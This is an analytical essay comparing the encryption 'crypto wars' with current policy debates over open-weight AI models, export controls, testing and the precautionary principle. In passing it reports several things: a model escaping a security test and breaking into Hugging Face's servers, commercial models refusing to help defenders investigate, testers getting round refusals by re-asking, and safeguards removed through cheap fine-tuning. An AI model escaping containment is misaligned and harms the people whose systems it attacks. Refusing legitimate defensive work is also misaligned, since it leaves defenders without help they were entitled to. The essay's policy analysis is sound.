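Wiretap counts also leave out cases in which agents chose not to apply. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes an FBI official who said that agents don't pursue a wiretap when they expect the target to use encryption. Authorized wiretaps have fallen 58% since 2015, which fits her explanation, but much of the latest drop happened because the Drug Enforcement Administration had finished clearing a backlog.

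The FBI damaged its credibility by overstating how many locked phones it couldn't open. For months officials said that encryption had kept the bureau out of nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. The FBI then withdrew the figure, saying in a statement quoted by KGOU that it had counted devices more than once across three databases. According to Stanford CIS (2018), a research centre at Stanford's law school, a contractor had allegedly also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018) cites a *Washington Post* estimate of between 1,000 and 2,000 phones. Officials had been asking Congress to act on a number several times too high, although even the lower estimate is a lot of phones.

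### The golden age of surveillance

Swire and Ahmad argued in 2012 that police had gained far more from digital technology than they had lost to encryption, and that they were living in a "golden age of surveillance". Swire had chaired the White House working group that prepared the 1999 change, and the article had funding from Google, Intel and Microsoft, so readers have reason to check the claim, and much of it is easy to check. *Testimony by Peter Swire* (2015) lists three gains: phone location records, records of who contacts whom, and databases about nearly everything else people do. People sent more than six trillion text messages in 2010, and phone companies could hand over the content of most of them.

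Swire doubted that end-to-end encryption would spread widely, because people who lost their keys would lose their messages, but WhatsApp turned it on for everyone the following year. His larger argument still has force, since location records don't depend on reading messages. But a record of who called whom can't always replace a record of what they said. A detective may know that two suspects exchanged forty messages on the night of a murder without being able to prove what they were planning.

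Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, sees the same abundance of data as a downside of the 1990s victory, arguing in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that the settlement traded privacy for encryption. In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to fund the internet and put no limits on companies' collection of personal data. Two years later it freed encryption. Companies quickly used encryption to protect credit card payments, but large email providers did not build in tools such as PGP, which would have stopped them from reading people's mail. Police could then get much of what they wanted by asking the companies.

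Whittaker suspects that this made it easier for the security services to give up control of encryption, though she admits she has no hard proof. The NSA also had covert methods. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme called BULLRUN, which included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption. So the years after 2000 were not a clean test of what happens when governments lose access, because they kept a good deal of it by other means after losing the public argument.

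### What access costs, and what blocking it costs

The 1990s export controls weakened security for everyone, and some of the damage appeared much later. Kehl and colleagues report that in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick Android and Apple devices into using the short encryption keys that American companies had once made for export. Engineers had left the old option in their software, and by then an attacker could crack such a key within hours.

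More recently, in 2024, US officials disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large phone companies and reached systems they used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. That December, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position*, an FBI official said that the bureau supported encryption but wanted companies to manage it "much like in telecommunications", the industry whose wiretap systems the hackers had reached.

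Salt Typhoon is only indirect evidence against key escrow, because it involved wiretap systems rather than a store of escrowed keys. But ZwillGen, a law firm that works for technology companies, argues that stored keys would attract the same kind of hacker. The legal paper *Talking in the Dark* distinguishes safeguards on warrants from safeguards on the access mechanism. A judge can stop a police officer from misusing a key but can't stop a foreign spy from stealing it. Former NSA and Homeland Security chiefs reached a similar conclusion in 2015, saying that stronger encryption would serve the country better (quoted in Preneel, 2026, *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*).

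The officials' best evidence concerns child abuse. *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate* (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms sent seven million fewer incidents to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2024 than in 2023. The clearing house blamed the drop mainly on Meta, which had made end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger. Meta executives had warned before the change that reports would fall sharply. Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues include two former advisers to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, but the fall in reports doesn't depend on their judgement.

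Many reports concern copies of known images, so seven million missing incidents do not mean seven million failed investigations. Still, abuse is unlikely to have fallen by nearly that much. Access to messages can also matter greatly in a single case. In Digital Watch's *Ensuring the online coexistence of human rights & child safety*, an FBI official describes how messages helped investigators understand what had led to a teenager's suicide and find other possible victims.

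This argument differs from Freeh's, however. He wanted police to be able to read a suspect's messages with a judge's approval. The missing reports used to come from companies that scanned their customers' messages without a warrant or a particular suspect. Key escrow would not bring those reports back unless somebody used the keys to scan everyone's messages.

On the other side, Whittaker describes a Nebraska mother who went to prison after Meta gave police unencrypted Messenger messages about her daughter's abortion. Whether people see this as a success for lawful access or as a harm will depend on whether they support Nebraska's law. Requiring a warrant helps protect people from police who act outside the law, but it doesn't protect them from laws they consider unjust.

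### Encryption law in 2026

The dispute is now mostly about end-to-end encryption, and countries have taken different approaches. Hatta's *The Geopolitics of Cryptography* sorts the rules of twenty jurisdictions into five types, from permissive regulation to outright prohibition.

Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets the government order companies to build new ways of helping investigators, although the government may not demand a "systemic weakness". Britain has had similar powers since 2016. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of people abroad. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, so it now holds the keys to their backups and can produce readable data under a legal order. American officials objected to the British order. In August 2025 they said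 Britain had backed down, but the press soon reported a second order that covered only British users.

The American objection illustrates what Swire and Ahmad call the "least trusted country" problem. If Apple builds a way for Britain to access users' data, other governments can demand to use it too, and the data is only as safe as the least trustworthy of them allows.

In the European Union, the main proposal was to scan messages for child abuse images, and opponents called it "Chat Control". One technique runs on the user's phone and compares each picture with a library of known images before the picture is encrypted. Raghavan and colleagues report that an earlier version would have made scanning compulsory, and that the European Parliament rejected an expansion of the plan in March 2026.

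The United States still has no federal law requiring access to encrypted messages, but a state court has now restricted encryption on one platform. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. Meta had announced that month that Instagram would drop its optional end-to-end encryption, and in August a judge ordered Meta to keep the feature off for five years. The judge left Facebook's encryption alone because few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook.

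*Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"*, updates Swire and Ahmad's work. It describes five ways end-to-end encryption works in practice and concludes that the encryption blocks lawful access less often than people assume. For example, a message may be unreadable in transit but available from a cloud backup. The article also points out that the same technology protects web traffic and remote connections to office networks, and that US and EU law now require a security design that depends on it. A broad limit on end-to-end encryption would therefore conflict with those laws. This is a good objection to a broad limit, but it doesn't apply to a rule about one feature of Instagram, which would not affect office networks.

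### How secure is the verdict?

"Governments should not restrict encryption" covers several measures, and the evidence for it is much better for some than for others.

| Measure | Security of the verdict against it | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Banning strong encryption or capping key lengths | Very high | Banks, hospitals and governments depend on strong encryption |
| Making every service keep a way in | Fairly high | Hackers and other governments could use it too |
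| Scanning pictures on everyone's phone | Moderate | It would find abuse but would search people nobody suspects |
| Keeping end-to-end encryption out of children's accounts on social networks | Low | Strangers can contact children there, and adults have other apps |
| Breaking into a suspect's phone with a warrant | Very low | It affects one person at a time |

The last measure has support from people who disagree about much else. In CSIS's *The Crypto Wars Are Over*, the security analyst James Lewis argues that it is too late to restrict end-to-end encryption. He would let everyone use it and let police, with a court's approval, defeat it by any available method. The FBI did this in 2016, when an outside company found a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone that Apple had refused to unlock. But investigators who rely on a security hole have a reason not to tell anyone who could fix it. Swire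 and the other members of President Obama's review group wanted the government to get nearly all such holes fixed quickly, with only temporary exceptions approved by senior officials.

A critic who uses encryption as a comparison case should therefore specify which measure the argument supports. Confidence of 0.9 in the verdict seems reasonable if the argument is for an outright ban. But even 0.5 would be high if the argument is for keeping a feature out of children's accounts, so the comparison would do little to discredit the premise.

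## Whether the encryption case carries over to AI models

The enforcement argument about open-weight models is that users can remove a model's safeguards, its developer can't monitor what they do with it, and nobody can withdraw it after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, makes all three claims. The safeguards hardly mattered in the institute's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

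All three claims also fit things that nearly everyone thinks should be legal.

| | Encryption software | Printed chemistry book | Open-source web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users remove safeguards? | Yes, a programmer can delete a key escrow feature | Yes, they can ignore the warnings | Yes, they can edit the code |
| Can the maker monitor use? | No | No | No |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | No | Hardly, once people own copies | No |

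As an argument for banning open-weight models in general, the three claims therefore prove too much.

AISI limits its conclusion to models with dangerous capabilities, for which it concludes that open release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also grants that people can run open models privately, adapt them and use them for safety research. The three claims explain why a dangerous model would be worse if it were open, but separate evidence has to show that a particular model is dangerous.

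### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the press reported that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open models. The industry replied on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

The letter argues that open models let hospitals, universities and small companies use AI without depending on one supplier, and let outsiders find flaws that the developer of a closed model might miss. It concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The companies therefore accept most of the enforcement argument but deny that prohibition is the right response.

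Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that barring American businesses from Chinese models "does nothing to address this risk", because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. Instead, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

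Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He also conceded that the extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Neither side was defending a ban, so a critic who argues against one hasn't answered Amodei. The two sides disagree about timing. The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release, when a model hasn't harmed anyone yet. An article in Tech Policy Press accepted the companies' view that a ban is "a terrible idea" but argued that rejecting a ban doesn't exempt open models from a duty to reduce risks.

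Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones.

*America Should Out-Open China*, published by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, made the most direct appeal to the crypto wars. It argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen the Clipper chip, so the chip would have weakened only honest people's encryption. It calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". It concedes that open AI, like encryption and cryptocurrency, "WILL empower criminals as well as dissidents", but proposes punishing criminal conduct rather than controlling everyone's tools.

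Its example is a break-in that same month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An OpenAI model had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help investigate, they refused to process the attacker's commands, so it finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model running on its own machines.

This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders. It is weaker evidence for open release, because Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, not necessarily one that everyone could download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests two alternatives: a vetted model that important defenders keep in-house, or an emergency mode that lets identified responders bypass a hosted model's safeguards. The Clipper argument is also a weak objection to testing, because testing needn't make the defenders'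 models weaker.

### What a model can do that encryption can't

Encryption mainly protects people. Criminals use it to hide, and ransomware gangs use it to lock other people's files, but it doesn't help them break into a hospital's network, whereas a model can. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Hendrycks and colleagues had given a frequently updated browser as an example of software where attackers lack a lasting advantage. The result suggests that even a short delay between publishing a fix and delivering it can give attackers enough time to build a working attack.

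This difference weakens the comparison with encryption, but models' many uses also bring many benefits. The same ability could help Firefox's developers decide which fixes to ship first.

The size of the worst harm matters more. Encryption can hide a terrorist plot, but the plotters still have to get their weapons elsewhere. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Most people think encryption should be legal, but we can infer very little from that about a technology that could do this.

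But the difference helps an advocate only when the model has the relevant ability. AISI tested hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. In biology, the largest laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. Someone who wants to restrict a model because it is good at hacking can't justify the restriction by citing the deaths a pandemic could cause.

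### Chips, copies and export controls

A programmer can write a strong encryption program in a page or so of code. Training a leading AI model takes a great many advanced chips. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacturing. Governments can therefore control a physical object, the chips, which they couldn't do with encryption, and this affects whether a restriction can work.

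The argument from chip controls applies mainly to models that nobody has trained yet. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that these controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Running a published model can also take many chips. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips for running it, so a fraudster with a laptop wouldn't get much use from downloading it. But he might not have to wait long for a similar model he could run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year or less.

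The evidence on chip controls is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive models. Smugglers have also evaded the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

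Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. That month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that American limits on both chips and distillation were threatening Chinese developers. The threat is plausible, and what those developers release over the next year or so will help show how serious it is. According to an article in Just Security, export controls can hinder and delay rivals but can no longer determine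 who leads in AI.

Export controls on software can work, even though PGP spread abroad despite them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked because Anthropic ran Mythos and Fable on its own servers. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it. Training such a model takes longer than a day, so the order didn't lead Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, but it did give the company a selling point.

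Even the 1990s controls had some effect, since they kept encryption weak in many American products for years. The encryption case therefore supports only the narrower lesson that an export control can't recall a file that is already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

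### How far open models trail closed ones

By the late 1990s, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so an American limit did little to stop anyone from getting it. The best open AI models, which are mostly Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own measure of hacking ability, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

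Other measures give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag may look shorter on public questions because developers have trained open models on them, deliberately or not.

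AISI's results may not apply to real attacks either, because nobody was defending its simulated networks. AISI also cautions that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A lag of about six months makes withholding a leading model more useful than withholding encryption was. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to fix the flaws it finds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander cites a similar lead as a reason not to ban open models now. But the lag can't justify withholding a model for five years, because an equivalent would probably be available for most of that time.

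American companies may also be able to lengthen the lag. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, blocking distillation would slow the development of foreign alternatives. The US government could not slow foreign cryptographers this way, because they could work from published mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October, but it is too early to know how much they will help.

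### Testing a model and weakening encryption

Key escrow makes the product that everyone uses less secure, whereas testing a model before release doesn't change its weights. The main security objection to key escrow therefore doesn't apply to the testing Amodei wants, and this is probably the most important difference between his proposal and the Clipper chip.

When a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter, as Anthropic did in June, but users of an open model can remove filters. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer. If they don't, the only remedy may be to withhold the model, and mandatory testing could then amount to a ban on open models that fail. That is consistent with opposing a ban on open models "as a category", but a developer would reasonably want to know the passing score in advance.

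The foreign-products objection from the 1990s also applies to testing. Amodei says testing would need to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China has no interest in AI-made biological weapons either. Governments were far from global testing in August 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that month that even the White House's voluntary review of leading models apparently didn't cover open ones.

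### From open weights to everything else

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht warns that worries about open models will spread to closed ones. He expects security officials to ask first whether people can train away an open model's safeguards, and then whether rivals can distil a model that is available online, whether a paying customer could get around its safeguards, and whether someone could steal the weights from a data centre. Leicht considers these fair questions. But companies can only answer that such things are unlikely or would take time, and he doesn't expect that to satisfy an intelligence official or an alarmed politician.

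Part of his warning is that the argument proves too much. If the general premise is that governments should control any access that might put a dangerous ability in the wrong hands, it covers every leading model, however its developer provides it. The rest is a slippery slope argument, because he predicts that each incident will bring another restriction and that few will ever go away.

A narrower rule might stop the extension. Suppose governments restricted access only where nobody could undo a mistake.

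| Worry | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Someone strips an open model's safeguards | No |
| A rival distils a hosted model | It can close the account but can't recall the copy |
| A customer gets around the safeguards | It can close the account and fix the weakness |
| A thief takes the weights | No |

This rule would spare most paying customers but still cover distillation and theft. The capability threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead stops the extension by exempting weaker models. It gives no criterion for which kinds of access to models above the threshold are safe enough. Amodei's testing rule is meant to cover closed models as well as open weights.

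None of these rules sets an acceptable level of remaining risk. A government that demands certainty will object to every form of access, including locked data centres, because someone could always break in. Weighing the harm prevented against the benefit lost, as with any dual-use technology, would avoid this problem. The government accepted an imperfect filter on Fable, but according to Leicht it later refused to publish its framework for access to leading models. Developers therefore have no stated rule to rely on.

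The restrictions haven't followed Leicht's order so far. The government restricted Anthropic's hosted models in June and foreign data centres in November, while Zhou reported in mid-October that it still hadn't banned Chinese open models. This fits another of Leicht's claims, that encryption escaped control because it was "so mercurial as to escape any grasp", whereas AI depends on large data centres and heavy investment. If he is right, the government's defeat in the crypto wars is a poor guide to whether it will succeed in controlling AI.

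Leicht accepts that some restrictions are justified and looks for ways to spread the power to impose them. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing models that intelligence agencies can't claim to be the only experts. These measures might slow the extension, though none is a rule about which access to allow.

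### Who a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to calculate when withholding a model helps. It divides the people affected into defenders, sophisticated adversaries such as foreign intelligence services, and opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. If a developer withholds a model, people in each group may still find an adequate substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model or downloading a foreign one.

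The model gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds substitutes. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. If *q* is how useful the ability is to a group, releasing the model today raises the ability that the group can expect to have after *t* years by

*q*e^(−λ*t*).

The exponential term is the chance that the group would not yet have found a substitute. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from release because it would soon have had the ability anyway.

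The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table adds a rate of zero for opportunists and sets *q* at 1 for everyone. The harm and benefit figures are invented.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release | Effect of one unit of ability | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 10 units of harm prevented | 5.0 prevented |
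| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 | 8 units of harm caused | 3.1 caused |
| Opportunists | 0% | 1.00 | 1 unit of harm caused | 1.0 caused |

Release prevents 5.0 units of harm and causes 4.1, so it is slightly better than withholding. If opportunists are twice as harmful, release causes 5.1 units and withholding is slightly better. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, they gain only 0.05 from release, and release is clearly better even with the more harmful opportunists. Encryption in the late 1990s was close to this last case, because any competent spy service could already get strong encryption.

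The paper's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more expected time with the ability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Even then, release can be worse. If the ability is five times as useful to adversaries, for example, they can gain more from release than defenders do. The choice also depends on the benefits to ordinary users and the harm from an irreversible mistake.

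The model can also assess a head start for defenders. Suppose selected defenders get a model a year before everyone else. The head start is useful only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ* and adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, the chance of this within *τ* years is

*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*)).

In the paper's baseline, where defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If those rates are 0.5 and 4 instead, it works only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start is hardly better.

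The calculation assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant and doesn't depend on the other group's success, but one stolen copy posted online could supply everyone at once. The calculation also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Its basic version assumes that people can use a released model immediately, though a hospital might need months to set one up.

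The paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open release with removable safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't the probability that each policy is best. Permanent control is best in 32.3% of combinations when the inputs range more widely and in 7.7% when they range less widely. Nobody has measured the most important rates, so the model can show what a dispute depends on but not who is right.

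### Driving use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* gives another reason why withholding may fail. It argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will move to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers, which nobody monitors. In the welfare model's terms, users find substitutes quickly, with the added drawback that the authorities know less about what they are doing.

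As part of its evidence, the paper cites a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. That shows that employees break workplace rules, but they aren't the people whose misuse of AI is feared. The welfare model avoids mixing these groups by estimating substitutes for each one separately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities.

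It adds that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts a model can at least stop offering further training.

Because model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, the paper proposes moving the controls into AI chips. Special processors could log large training runs and slow a chip down if its owner failed to check in. This avoids the copying problem but brings back some of the Clipper chip's problems. The paper cites a concern that a remote off switch would deter buyers even in allied countries, much as American companies feared that foreigners would refuse escrowed encryption. It proposes requiring several parties to approve any use of the controls, which resembles splitting each Clipper key between two agencies.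 But a log of how much computing a company used reveals far less than a key to its messages, so the Clipper comparison is a stronger argument against an off switch than against record-keeping.

### Which measures the comparison counts against

The comparison with encryption gives different answers for different measures.

| Measure | Does the comparison count against it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
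| Banning all open-weight models | Yes | Its premise also covers encryption, books and open-source code |
| Barring American businesses from Chinese open models to prevent misuse | Yes | Criminals would still download them |
| Withholding models that would let novices make pandemic viruses | No | Encryption can't cause comparable harm |
| Limiting exports of advanced chips | No | Chips are physical and hard to make |
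| Testing capable models before release | No, if officials only test them | Testing doesn't weaken the product |
| Letting officials block any model that fails | Undecided | It depends on the passing score and on foreign alternatives |
| Withholding models that are very good at hacking | Undecided | It depends on whether defenders or attackers lose more time |
| Putting remote controls in AI chips | Undecided | Others might misuse the controls, as with key escrow |

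The bar on Chinese models also has a defence that doesn't depend on misuse. The House committee's report compares them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay to remove. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. For that argument, the right comparison would be closer to other foreign software that businesses depend on and can't fully inspect than to encryption. A critic would need to ask whether the committee's premise would justify barring all such software too.

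## Precautionary arguments

If Chinese models might misbehave in ways that ordinary tests miss, that is a reason to act before anyone has found the misbehaviour. Arguments like this usually depend on a general premise, the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". Its many versions range from some that would forbid almost everything to others that forbid nothing.

### Damage, evidence and remedy

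The philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that every version of the precautionary principle shares. The damage condition specifies the kind of harm, and the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm (Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). The third part, the remedy, can be anything from stopping the activity to funding research on alternatives. The table starts with a very strict rule and changes one part at a time.

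| Damage | Evidence needed | Remedy | AI models restricted | What else the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm to health | Nobody can rule it out | Ban | All of them | Kitchen knives, cookery books |
| Millions of deaths | Nobody can rule it out | Ban | Most capable ones | Much of virology |
| Millions of deaths | Novices do much better in a laboratory trial | Ban | Those that pass the trial's threshold | Any textbook that helps novices as much |
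| Millions of deaths | Nobody can rule it out | Pay for better screening of DNA orders | None | Nothing |

The first two rules prove too much. The third might not, because hardly any textbook would help a novice that much.

Official wordings vary in the same way. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes two of the best known. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes much further. It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

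The Rio wording is mild. As Turner and Hartzell note, a company could take no precautions and still comply, provided it didn't give scientific uncertainty as its reason. Advocates can use the wording to rebut a demand for proof of harm before any rule is adopted, but not to justify a particular ban.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. For example, banning a biology model might prevent an attack but might also delay a vaccine.

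Suppose that releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. Suppose also that banning it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an equally bad one, because scientists without the model might fail to stop an outbreak. A rule against anything that could cause a catastrophe forbids both the release and the ban.

Comparing the two risks does give an answer. The release has 100 expected deaths and the ban has 50, so the ban is safer. If the catastrophe that followed a ban would kill three million people, the ban would have 150 expected deaths and the release would be safer. But this is ordinary weighing of risks, which requires no special principle.

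Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones that kill more people. Someone worried that a chatbot could help a terrorist may not consider that AI could also help develop a vaccine.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man by assuming that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The first complaint is fair for most versions of the principle, but the Wingspread statement refers to threats of harm without specifying how serious they must be. The second complaint is weaker, because in the example above the rule forbids both options even though one risk is twice the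 other.

### Pascal's rival gods

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and the possible reward is infinite. On this view, belief is a kind of precaution against missing heaven or suffering in hell. The usual objection is that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes anyone who believes out of self-interest. Pascal's reasoning would then also recommend against belief, because it treats a bare possibility as a sufficient reason.

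Manson made the same objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which holds that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a remedy. According to Turner and Hartzell, he pointed out that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI might drive the work into a secret military laboratory that then loses control of a more dangerous system.

Some defenders of Pascal reply that only gods with actual worshippers should count. That is special pleading unless having worshippers makes a god more likely to exist. An advocate who dismisses the secret laboratory as far-fetched must likewise explain why it is less likely than the disaster the ban is meant to prevent. Such an explanation would be a good reply, but the argument would then rest on probabilities rather than on the mere possibility of disaster.

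### Testing the repairs

The simplest repair is to ignore any risk below a threshold size. Whether this helps with the example depends on the threshold chosen.

| Ignore risks below | Release (1 in 10,000) | Ban (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 in 15,000 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 1 in 50,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers reach the threshold, as they do in the last row. The middle row gives a definite answer, but an advocate who picked 1 in 15,000 only because it falls between the two risks would be guilty of special pleading, unlike a regulator who already used that figure for dams and aircraft.

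*Gardiner's conditions.* Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on what happens, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first option because 6 is better than 5. But if each option's better outcome has a probability of 0.99, the average value is 14.9 for the second option and only 6.99 for the first.

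Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The possible outcomes are realistic.

These conditions aren't special pleading, because they name no technology and each has a reason behind it. They fit buying insurance very well but fit a ban on AI badly. Many people care a great deal about the medicines AI might help discover, and a ban doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum if it could also lead to catastrophe.

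Steel objects that the conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. This limits what the repair can do, but Gardiner's rule could still help against someone who refuses a precaution that imposes little burden, such as screening DNA orders, which burdens honest scientists fairly little. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim to have found the principle's core, using examples of precautionary practices in navigation that can't be ranked as weaker or stronger. If that is right, we learn little about the other versions of the principle by refuting one.

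Steel wants precautions to be proportionate, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. He applies this to preventive war, arguing that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, the principle can't justify it.

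The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his method as choosing a safety target first and then using the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't produce a contradiction. In the example, the target might be to avoid any catastrophe that kills a million people. Bare possibility is too low a standard because it counts against the ban as well as the release. A standard somewhat above 1 in 20,000 counts only against the release. The choice of threshold has a justification beyond convenience, because a rule that forbids its own remedy is useless. Everyone also has to follow the same method.

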